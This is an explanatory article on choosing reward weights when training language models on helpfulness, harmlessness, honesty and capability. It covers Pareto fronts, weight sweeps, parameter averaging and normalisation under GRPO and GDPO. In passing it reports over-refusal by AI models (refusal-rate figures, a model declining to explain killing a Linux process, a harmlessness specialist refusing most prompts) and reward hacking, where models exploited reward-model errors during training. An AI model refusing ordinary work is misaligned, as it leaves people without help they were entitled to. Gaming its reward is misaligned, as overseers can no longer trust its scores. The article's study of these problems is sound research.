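# Visualising trade-offs among objectives when setting reward weights in AI training

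## Reward weights and the trade-offs they set

A reward weight is a number that sets how much one objective counts relative to the others when a developer trains an AI model on several objectives at once. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually want a model that is useful to the user, withholds dangerous help, is honest, and can do hard tasks such as mathematics and programming. These objectives partly conflict. A model that refuses more requests may do less harm, but it is also less useful. Raising one weight tends to improve one quality and worsen another, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. One way to decide is to train a range of candidate models first, plot their scores, sort them into groups, pick the candidate with the most acceptable mixture, and derive the weights from that choice.

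### Training on rewards

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the classic three-step recipe for turning it into an assistant. First, the developer trains the model on examples of questions and answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which rates how good any answer is with a single number. Finally, the language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers also subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from the starting model.

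That recipe needs only one reward. Developers now often use several, because users expect more of a model than correct answers; Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, list efficiency, safety, coherence and gender bias among the things that recent projects have trained for. The common practice is to multiply each reward by a weight and add up the results:

r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wn·rn

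Here r1 is the reward an answer earns on the first objective, w1 is that objective's weight, and n is the number of objectives. This is the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation because it reduces a list of numbers to one number, a scalar. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), the weights are positive and add up to 1 by convention. Making them add up to 1 doesn't limit the possible rankings of the answers, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

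Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A frank answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and a guarded answer scores 0.4 and 0.9 (the numbers are made up). With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the frank answer has the higher total reward, 0.70 to 0.65. With 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, the guarded answer has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.62, and training pushes the model towards guarded answers instead. Training depends on how the answers' rewards compare. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues examine, takes each answer's total reward, subtracts the average for the group of answers to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so training favours an answer only if its total reward is above the group average.

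The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model to call outside software tools. The model received a reward of 0 or 1 for the correct format and another from −3 to 3 for the correct call. With equal weights, the call reward can change the total six times as much as the format reward can.

Real training runs are more complicated than the formula. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the last training stage for its reasoning model of that name added together a reward for reasoning, a general reward, and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward was the share of words in the right language. DeepSeek kept it to make the output more readable, even though its own tests showed a slight loss of performance. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety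 set and earned only that set's reward, so the helpfulness and safety rewards were not added together. The balance between the two must therefore have depended on the mix of prompts as well as on any multiplier, and the weights alone would not show all of it.

### How developers measure the four objectives

Developers usually measure helpfulness with a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers for this purpose and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomly assigned. The developers kept only the pairs with a clear difference, and they matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The resulting score predicts DeepSeek-V3's judgements, which are a proxy for people's preferences, which are in turn a proxy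 for what would help them.

Developers measure harmlessness by the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmless response. A model that refuses everything would score 100%, so they also measure how often it refuses innocent requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, against 97.27% for its predecessor, and an over-refusal rate of 0.08%, against 0.05%. On these figures the gain in harmlessness looks real, but the rise in over-refusal is well within the margins of error. Anthropic also reported both measures in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Over-refusal was more visible in 2023, when some chat models, Lambert recounts, declined to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. For training, DeepSeek built its safety reward model from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

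Evaluators can easily confuse honesty with accuracy. A false statement may be a mistake or a lie, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates "accidental" errors from "deliberate" dishonesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests meant to measure honesty measure accuracy instead, or whether the model has its facts right. Their benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) tests honesty in two stages. The evaluator first elicits what the model takes to be true, then pressures it to say something else and checks whether the second statement contradicts the first. A model with a mistaken belief can therefore pass by sticking to it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, reports that it has over 1,500 examples in six categories. Prompts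 in one category invite the model to invent statistics, and those in another invite it to stand by a falsehood it has already produced.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) evaluated models for government use in Dutch. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, but the lowest honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. The two scores had a weak positive correlation across all the models, but a developer who judged both qualities by factuality alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 first for honesty.

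Capability is the easiest of the four to check, because many hard problems have answers that a computer can verify. DeepSeek used rules to check the model's final answers to mathematics problems against known solutions and to run its programs against prepared test cases. The company avoided reward models for this work because it had seen models exploit errors in the reward models during long training runs, which is known as reward hacking. Even these checks don't fully measure capability, since a program can pass every prepared test and still fail on a case the tests don't cover.

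All of these numbers are therefore stand-ins for quality. Lambert argues that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how useful the final model is to its users, and connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. With hard enough training, the score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

### Eight models and the Pareto front

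In an invented example, a developer has saved eight versions of a model, known as checkpoints, from training runs with different settings. Some runs used weighted sums with different weights. Others changed the mixture of prompts, or gave one reward only when another had passed a threshold, so a checkpoint may not have a list of weights. The developer has tested all eight on four measures, each scaled from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. The eight checkpoints are the candidate set, and each row of the table shows one checkpoint's four scores, which are its score vector.

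| Model (invented) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 55 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 86 | 62 | 72 | 79 |
| C | 80 | 74 | 75 | 78 |
| D | 74 | 82 | 78 | 74 |
| E | 66 | 88 | 84 | 70 |
| F | 60 | 93 | 82 | 66 |
| G | 78 | 72 | 74 | 76 |
| H | 72 | 70 | 90 | 72 |

Some comparisons need no opinion about what matters more. C scores higher than G on helpfulness (80 to 78), harmlessness (74 to 72), honesty (75 to 74) and capability (78 to 76). Whatever positive weights the developer chooses, C comes out ahead of G. In the standard definition, which Hayes and colleagues give for reinforcement learning, a model X dominates a model Y when

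sᵢ(X) ≥ sᵢ(Y) for every objective i, and sⱼ(X) > sⱼ(Y) for at least one objective j,

where sᵢ(X) is the score of X on objective i. The margins between C and G are small, and noise in the tests could account for them, but on the scores as they stand there is no reason to choose G.

No candidate dominates any of the other seven models. A has the highest helpfulness and capability, F the highest harmlessness, and H the highest honesty, so no other model can dominate them. B, C, D and E lead on no objective, but compared with any other model, each scores higher on at least one. For instance, every other model at least as harmless as D is less helpful. The Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of score vectors of all undominated models, here A, B, C, D, E, F and H.

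Whether a model is on the front depends on which candidates it is compared with. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, define the front relative to a given set of trained models. Under that definition, adding a ninth checkpoint with scores of 81, 75, 76 and 79 would remove C from the front, even if C did not change. Hayes and colleagues define the front over every policy that the training could produce, and nobody can list all of those policies for a language model.

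Dominance also orders only one of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models, C and G. To order the rest, the developer must decide how much harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth. With a weight of 0.25 on each objective, D and E tie for first place at 77.0. With 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.2 on each of the others, C leads with 77.4, and A and B, which had been last and second to last, follow at 77.0. These sums rank the eight finished models but do not show what a new training run with the same weights would produce.

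### Before, after or during the search

Preferences of this kind can enter at three points. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) call these *a priori*, *a posteriori* and interactive in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a survey of methods for such decisions.

A developer who states preferences before training picks the weights, trains one model and looks at the result. This takes the least work and is sometimes the right approach. Hayes and colleagues note that if the objectives are goods with known market prices, those prices can serve as the weights and one solution is enough. Honesty and harmlessness have no market price, and Mone and colleagues observe that in practice developers mostly find weights by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues call that procedure "a semi-blind manual process". The person choosing the weights is guessing at their effects, since doubling the weight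 on an objective need not double the result, and the search ends at the first acceptable model, which may be far from the best one available. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of the same engineering task, making a clutch engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study combined both aims into a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the aims, and some of them beat the published solution. The risk of settling for a merely acceptable model applies to language models too, but trying several combinations is harder because retraining a language model takes far more computation than retraining a clutch controller. Hayes and colleagues also object that the procedure leaves engineers to make decisions that belong to others, such as a government's decision about how to share a reservoir's water.

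Developers can instead produce the candidates first and state a preference after seeing them. Osika and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only at the moment of choice, so a developer asked for weights in advance may not yet have the preferences those weights are meant to express. A developer may have no view on whether harmlessness deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 and still know, on seeing the table, that 55 is too low. This approach requires training a set of models instead of one, and it makes the final decision harder. According to Osika and colleagues, the set can run to hundreds of solutions with five objectives, and comparing solutions can be overwhelming with as few as three or four objectives.

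In an interactive search, the developer ranks a few candidate models, the algorithm uses the ranking to decide what to train next, and the cycle repeats. This can avoid training models with trade-offs that nobody wants, but the early rankings are based on a small sample and influence all later training.

Anyone who chooses during or after the search has to compare the candidates, and the natural way is to plot them. Two objectives fit on a flat scatter plot, with one axis for each. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compares methods of training language models this way, by the fronts they reach on a chart of helpfulness against harmlessness. The eight invented models have four scores each, so a flat chart leaves out two of them. On a chart of helpfulness against harmlessness, H scores 72 and 70, and C, D and even G beat it on both, so the most honest model in the set looks like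 a plain mistake. On a chart of helpfulness against capability, A beats every other model on both, and there seems to be no trade-off. Four objectives give six such charts, one for each pair. Colour, extra axes or mathematical compression can bring back the missing scores, but only by making something else harder to see, such as the distances between models or the shape of the front.

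## Producing the set of candidate models

A chart can show only models that someone has trained, so the method of producing the candidates affects which trade-offs appear on it. The simplest method is to repeat the training with different weights, but this is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get many candidates from fewer training runs.

### Retraining with different weights

In a weight sweep, the developer chooses several weight settings and does a full training run with each. All the runs start from the same language model and use the same prompts and reward models, so any differences in the results come from the weights or from chance. The developer then tests the finished models and plots their score vectors.

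Each setting requires one training run, and the number of settings grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights move in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 11 possible settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on robot control, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that 100 sample points along each of n objectives make 100ⁿ combinations, or 100 million for four objectives.

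A coarser grid requires training fewer models but can miss trade-offs, since a small change in the weights sometimes changes the model a lot. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) conclude that a grid fine enough to avoid this is impractical for large models. In some of their experiments, they were able to train only one weighted-sum model for comparison, using equal weights.

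### Averaging the parameters of specialists

The cheaper method that Rame and colleagues proposed works on a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. (Researchers often call these "weights" too, but they are unrelated to reward weights.) The developer trains one specialist model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then averages the specialists' parameters, number by number:

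θ = λ1·θ1 + … + λn·θn

Here θ1 stands for all the parameters of the first specialist, λ1 is its share in the average, and the shares add up to 1. Every choice of shares gives a new model without further training. For two objectives, the developer does two training runs, then varies the shares in steps of 0.1 to get 11 models to test.

The average of two working models may not work. Rame and colleagues assume that, on every reward, the averaged model scores at least as high as the same average of the specialists' scores. They tested this on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. For news summaries, one reward model rated completeness and the other factual accuracy. The averaged models lay above the straight line between the two specialists on the chart, as the assumption requires, and their front had much the same shape as the front from a weight sweep. To compare the fronts, they measured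 the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and the sweep 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and the sweep 1.186. Averaging therefore came close to the sweep with a fraction of the training.

Averaging did much worse in a later test. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, averaging a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist produced a front entirely below the one from a weight sweep. The likely reason is that these specialists had moved very far apart, and the mathematical argument of Rame and colleagues applies only while the specialists' parameters stay close together. The harmlessness specialist, for example, refused most prompts. Some of Rame and colleagues' tests were also easier, because their reward models for question answering and for a chat assistant all scored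 whether an answer was adequate, so the scores conflicted less.

### One model that takes the weights as input

A developer can also train a single model to make different trade-offs among objectives on request. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Rewards-in-Context. The developer scores every response in a data set on every objective, writes those scores into the prompt, and trains the model to produce the response that received them. After training, the developer requests a particular trade-off by writing the desired scores into the prompt.

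A fixed rule converts each weight into a target score, which is specified in the prompt. With n objectives, a weight of 1/n or more sets the target to the highest score in the training data, and a smaller weight sets a proportionally lower target. For example, if helpfulness has a weight of 0.4 and three other objectives have 0.2 each, the target is the maximum for helpfulness and four-fifths of the way from the lowest score to the highest for the others. If all four weights are 0.25, every target is the maximum, which may be more than any response can achieve.

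This method needs one training run, after which a sweep of the weights requires only testing. However, the model may not deliver the requested balance. Yang and colleagues built a robot controller that takes preferences as numbers or as phrases such as "run economically". They found the same problem in their training data, where the stated preference often did not match the recorded behaviour. They trained on all the recordings, then again on those that few or no others dominated. Their test of success, which also applies to language models, was that the result for an intermediate set of weights should lie between the results for the weights on either side. A developer can check this by joining the plotted points in the order of the input weights and looking for places where the line doubles back.

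### Searching for a set with a large hypervolume

All of these methods need a list of weights or shares to try. Mukherjee and colleagues instead search directly for a set of models that covers the front well, as measured by hypervolume.

With two objectives, the hypervolume of a set of models is an area on a chart. If helpfulness runs to the right and harmlessness runs upwards, both from 0 to 1, each model has a rectangle with one corner at zero and the opposite corner at the model's scores. The hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. In the invented example, model A scores 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.55 for harmlessness, so its rectangle has an area of 0.495. Model C scores 0.80 and 0.74, so its rectangle has an area of 0.592. The two overlap in an area of 0.440, so together they cover 0.647. Adding G changes nothing, because its rectangle lies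 inside C's. Adding B, at 0.86 and 0.62, fills a small corner between A and C and raises the total by 0.0042. With more objectives, the rectangles become boxes, and the total depends on how the developer scales each score and where the boxes start.

The method, called HaM, trains several models together to make this total as large as possible. For two models X and Y it maximises

s1(X)·s2(X) + s1(Y)·s2(Y) − min(s1(X), s1(Y))·min(s2(X), s2(Y)).

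The first two terms are the areas of the rectangles, and the last is their overlap. The formula therefore rewards models for scoring well and for differing from each other, whereas two separate weighted-sum runs may produce models with nearly the same scores. The general formula has a term for every group of models, which means 31 terms for five models and more than a million for twenty.

HaM works from a fixed data set of responses. It calculates the scores in its formula from the probability that a model gives to each response, counting highly rewarded responses more. These scores are not average rewards, so HaM doesn't directly maximise the hypervolume of the test scores shown on the chart. To save memory, the five models in the main experiments share everything except their final layer.

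Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context and with five weighted-sum models, using language models of 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They counted one front as dominating another if every point on the second was dominated by some point on the first. For helpfulness and harmlessness, HaM dominated both other methods in one of three settings, only the weighted-sum models in another, and neither in the last. For harmlessness and humour, it dominated both in all three settings. For all three objectives together, it dominated both in two of three settings.

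The team sorted 200 test prompts into clusters and plotted each model's scores on each cluster separately, so each point on these charts represents one model's performance on one kind of prompt. Some of the spread along the front therefore comes from differences between the prompts, and a developer who picked a point would be choosing a model's behaviour on that kind of prompt, not its overall behaviour.

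### Two recent experiments with language models

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* describes GAPO, which combines the objectives at a different stage of training. The algorithm computes a gradient for each objective, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that objective's score. An older algorithm, multiple-gradient descent, mixes the gradients so that every objective improves at once. However, the smallest gradient has the most influence on the mixture, and it often belongs to an objective that is already near its best. GAPO corrects this by dividing each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before mixing them.

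The experiment trained a version of Mistral-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the results on held-out prompts from the training data set. The first two columns are average reward-model scores, which can be negative, and the last is the share of responses rated harmless.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
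| Helpfulness specialist | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Harmlessness specialist | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |
| GAPO, divided by length squared | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.19% |

Both versions of GAPO dominate Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. This result overstates GAPO's advantage, because the two methods have different aims. The GAPO team suspects that the starting model already nearly met the limit, so Safe RLHF soon stopped optimising for more harmlessness. A stricter limit might have produced a different model.

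The scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, which favours any method that exploits their errors. As a check, the team had GPT-4o judge answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. The version of GAPO that divides by length beat Safe RLHF on this test too. It also beat the other version of GAPO by a wide margin, although the two had received similar scores from the reward models.

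Each row of the table describes a single model. To draw a front, the team used a variant, P-GAPO, that multiplies each rescaled gradient by a preference weight. The resulting chart plots two objectives for P-GAPO, a weighted sum of rewards, and parameter averaging, each at four weight settings. P-GAPO mostly did better than the weighted sum at the balanced settings of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Four points per method are enough to compare the methods at those settings, but not to determine the shape of the front between the points.

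*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that recalculates the balance between rewards at each training step, using a shortcut that avoids comparing gradients across billions of parameters. Each run trains one model on two rewards. The main charts plot each reward over the course of training, and the paper draws no Pareto front. With GPT-2 (125 million parameters), PAMA beat both a weighted sum and a version of multiple-gradient descent on positive sentiment and on length.

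With the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, PAMA scored 0.44 on harmlessness, against −0.13 for the weighted sum and −0.28 for multiple-gradient descent. The order was reversed on length, where PAMA scored 3.14, the weighted sum 5.35 and multiple-gradient descent 9.08. None of the three models dominates another on these test scores, although He and Maghsudi describe PAMA as consistently better. They used only one random seed for this experiment, so chance may account for some of the differences. A scatter plot of the three models would have shown the trade-off much more clearly than separate training curves do.

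### Why no weighted sum selects B

Even a perfect weight sweep can miss some undominated models, and B in the invented example is one of them. Take 60% of A's scores and add 40% of C's:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6·A + 0.4·C | 86 | 62.6 | 72 | 79.2 |
| B | 86 | 62 | 72 | 79 |

The mixture equals B on helpfulness and honesty and beats it on harmlessness and capability. Now choose any weights, as long as all four are above zero, and write W(X) for the weighted sum of model X's scores. Because a weighted sum only multiplies and adds, the mixture's total is 0.6·W(A) + 0.4·W(C), and since the mixture is nowhere worse than B and somewhere better,

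0.6·W(A) + 0.4·W(C) > W(B).

The left side is an average of W(A) and W(C), and an average can't be larger than both of the numbers being averaged, so at least one of A and C has a higher total than B. This holds for every set of positive weights, so B never comes first, even though no candidate dominates it.

For example, suppose the weight on harmlessness rises while the other three objectives share the rest equally. A ranks first until that weight reaches about 0.11, and then C does. The leading model's harmlessness jumps from 55 to 74, and even a finer grid of weights would not select B, which scores 62. A developer can still get a model like B in other ways, such as by setting a threshold on one reward or stopping a weighted-sum run early.

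Weighted sums miss models only where the front curves inwards. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example where it curves outwards. Each answer is a number y between 0 and 1, and the two rewards are 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². Equal weights lead to y = 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both rewards, while switching at random between 0 and 1 averages only 0.5 on each. With weights of w on the first reward and 1 − w on the second, the best answer is y = 1 − w, so sweeping w from 0 to 1 can reach every trade-off.

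### Other ways to reach the gap between A and C

Chebyshev scalarisation, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, replaces the sum with a rule about the worst shortfall. The developer notes the best score on each objective, here 90, 93, 90 and 80, and selects the model X with the smallest value of

max over i of wᵢ·(zᵢ − sᵢ(X)),

where zᵢ is the best score on objective i. Take weights of 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.1 for harmlessness, 0.1 for honesty and 0.3 for capability. B falls short by 4, 31, 18 and 1 points, which the weights turn into 2.0, 3.1, 1.8 and 0.3, so its worst value is 3.1. The worst value is 3.8 for A, 5.0 for C, and at least 6.0 for every other model, so B comes first. In a weighted sum with the same four numbers, A comes first with 81.5 and B second with 80.1.

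Suitable weights exist for every undominated model. Each weight can be 1 divided by the model's shortfall on that objective, with the targets raised slightly first if any shortfall is zero. The model's weighted shortfalls then all equal 1, so a rival could do better only with a smaller shortfall on every objective, and would then dominate the model.

Training on such a rule is harder than ranking finished models with it. The rule applies to a model's average scores, so a developer can't calculate it for each answer and average the results. Takakura and colleagues list the worst-case score as one alternative to a weighted sum, along with a smoothed version that lies between the worst case and the average. Standard training algorithms don't handle such objectives directly, so their algorithm replaces the objective with a linear approximation at each step. Even with a suitable algorithm, training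 can only reach a trade-off that the language model is capable of.

The developer could also keep both A and C and answer each request with A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. As Takakura and colleagues note, expected reward is linear in the probabilities of a model's responses, so the combined system's average scores would be exactly those of the mixture (86, 62.6, 72 and 79.2). The system therefore dominates B on average scores. But each request gets either A's answer or C's, not an intermediate one. A user who sent the same harmful request three times would have about a 94% chance of reaching A, the less harmless model, at least once. The developer could assign each user permanently to one model, but then 60% of users would always get A. Running two models also takes more memory than running one.

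Averaging the parameters of A and C in the same proportions would give a single model. If Rame and colleagues' assumption held for this pair, that model would score at least as well as the random mixture on every objective. The developer would have to test this first, given the GAPO results.

An empty stretch between A and C on a chart may therefore mean that no model with those scores is possible, but it may also mean that the weights were too far apart. The front may curve inwards there, so that maximising a weighted sum always leads to a model on one side of the gap or the other. Or training may have stalled. He and Maghsudi prove only that PAMA approaches a point where no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once, and a model can reach such a point well short of the front.

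The developer can investigate a gap in the front by trying intermediate weights, using a Chebyshev rule and averaging the models on either side. If even one new model falls in the gap, the gap came from the search. If every attempt fails, a real limit becomes more likely, but only for that starting model, data and training procedure. Rame and colleagues point out that an improvement in any of these three could move the front.

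## How reward weights turn into trained behaviour

A reward's influence on the trained model depends on its weight, how much the reward varies from one answer to the next, how the training algorithm rescales the rewards, and how easily the model can earn each one. A weight of 0.3 on harmlessness therefore does not give harmlessness 30% of the influence. Two developers who choose the same weights can end up with quite different models, and a developer who halves a weight may see almost no change.

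### Units and spread

Training compares answers to the same prompt, so a reward matters only when it differs between those answers. Suppose harmlessness has a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, and the prompt asks for a soup recipe. Every answer scores 1.0 for harmlessness, which adds 0.7 to every total, so helpfulness alone determines which answers training favours. On a prompt about explosives, the answers may differ only in harmlessness. A rough measure of a reward's influence on a prompt is its weight multiplied by its standard deviation across the answers.

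A reward's spread also depends on its units, as in the tool-calling experiment described earlier. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Two is better than one*, when they trained models on mathematics without an answer key. One reward was the share of sampled answers that agreed with a given answer, from 0 to 1. The other measured the model's confidence in its own words, on a scale that depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When they combined the two rewards before normalising, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the training updates as the agreement reward, and test accuracy fell.

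*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example with four answers and three rewards. The third reward's standard deviation is about nine times as large as each of the others'. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the third reward alone supplies about 91% of the variance of the total.

### What GRPO does to the total

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced earlier, normalises only the total reward, not its parts, within each group of answers to a prompt. The result is an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training pushes the model towards an answer or away from it:

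Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here Rⱼ is the total reward of answer j.

Liu and colleagues show what this does in the simplest case, with two answers to a prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The last column gives the result of their alternative, GDPO, before its final step.

| Total rewards of the two answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
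| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.4142 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −1.4142 and 1.4142 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |

In the second row, the better answer earns both rewards and the worse one earns neither. In the first row, the better answer earns only one. GRPO produces the same training signal in both cases because it divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which grows in proportion to the gap between them.

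With two answers, this means the weights determine which answer gets the positive advantage but not how large that advantage is. In the earlier example of household chemicals, the frank answer has the higher total whenever the helpfulness weight is above 4/9, or about 0.44. Its advantage is then 0.7071 whether that weight is 0.45 or 0.95. In larger groups, the weights also affect the size of the advantages, because they change the relative distances between the totals.

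On the tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation so that totals of 0 and 2 would give a stronger signal than totals of 0 and 1. Across five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0% of test outputs were in the correct format, compared with 76.33% with ordinary GRPO.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on training models to caption images, extends the analysis to rewards that can take any value. Ye and colleagues prove that, for fixed competing answers, GRPO gives the same advantage to all answers with the same weighted total. An accurate but clumsy caption can thus get the same signal as a fluent but less accurate one. They treat this as a defect, but it is also what a weighted sum means, since a developer who has decided that a point of accuracy is worth a point of fluency should be indifferent between those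 two captions.

### Normalising each reward first

The remedy in Liu and colleagues' paper is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. It normalises every reward separately within the group and applies the weights afterwards:

Aₖⱼ = (rₖⱼ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

Aⱼ = w₁·A₁ⱼ + … + wₙ·Aₙⱼ

Here rₖⱼ is the reward of answer j on objective k. A final step subtracts the mean of Aⱼ over the whole training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

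GDPO removes the effect of units, because multiplying a reward by 100 also multiplies its standard deviation by 100. On tool calling, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.18% to 32.81% and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.33% to 80.66%. Hu and colleagues, who were testing their own method, found a smaller advantage in an independent comparison on programming. For four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, GDPO's average score differed from GRPO's by −0.01, −0.19, +0.12 and +1.60 percentage points.

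Other developers have adopted the method. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a model that judges the safety of AI agents. It was trained with GDPO, using weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on three parts of the judgement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that users of the TRL training library can select this kind of normalisation with one setting. According to the guide, each reward then contributes in proportion to its weight.

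That is too simple. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive the objective that GDPO follows under simplifying assumptions. On each prompt, the weight on reward k is in effect

wₖ / σₖ,

where σₖ is the reward's standard deviation across the answers to that prompt. Suppose two rewards have equal weights, and on some prompt helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.20 and harmlessness 0.02. GDPO then treats a difference of 0.02 in harmlessness as equal to a difference of 0.20 in helpfulness. If the answers to the next prompt vary more in harmlessness than in helpfulness, the exchange rate reverses. A tiny, possibly meaningless difference in a reward model's scores can therefore count for a lot. The problem mainly affects continuous rewards. With four answers and a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless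 the answers all tie.

A weight sets the value of one unit of a reward under GRPO, and of one standard deviation of that reward under GDPO. A developer who keeps the same weights when switching between the two algorithms therefore changes the trade-off.

### An experiment with four length weights

Liu and colleagues also tested how much changing a reward's weight affects a model's behaviour when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, on competition mathematics for 500 steps, generating 16 answers to each problem. An answer earned a correctness reward of 1 if its result was right, and a length reward of 1 if it had at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

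The table gives results on problems from AIME, a hard American school competition. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that were correct, and the second is the percentage that went over the length limit. Before this training, the model's figures were 55.4 and 85.6.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
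| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight hardly changed the share of overlong answers. On AIME under GRPO, the share went from 2.1% to 2.5% and then to 2.3%. Those differences come to one or two answers out of 480, because AIME has only 30 problems a year and the model answered each 16 times. The share rose more clearly only at a weight of 0.25, where about 95% of answers still stayed within the limit. On MATH, an easier set of problems, the share over the limit never went above 0.6%.

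A likely reason is that the weight often drops out of the calculation. Write w for the length weight. An answer's total reward is then one of four values:

| Answer | Ordinary length reward | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, the totals in the middle column are either w or 0. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is proportional to w, so the push towards short answers is just as strong when w is 0.25 as when it is 1.0. The weight affects the result only when some answers are right and others wrong. Even then, the four kinds of answer rank in the same order for every w between 0 and 1.

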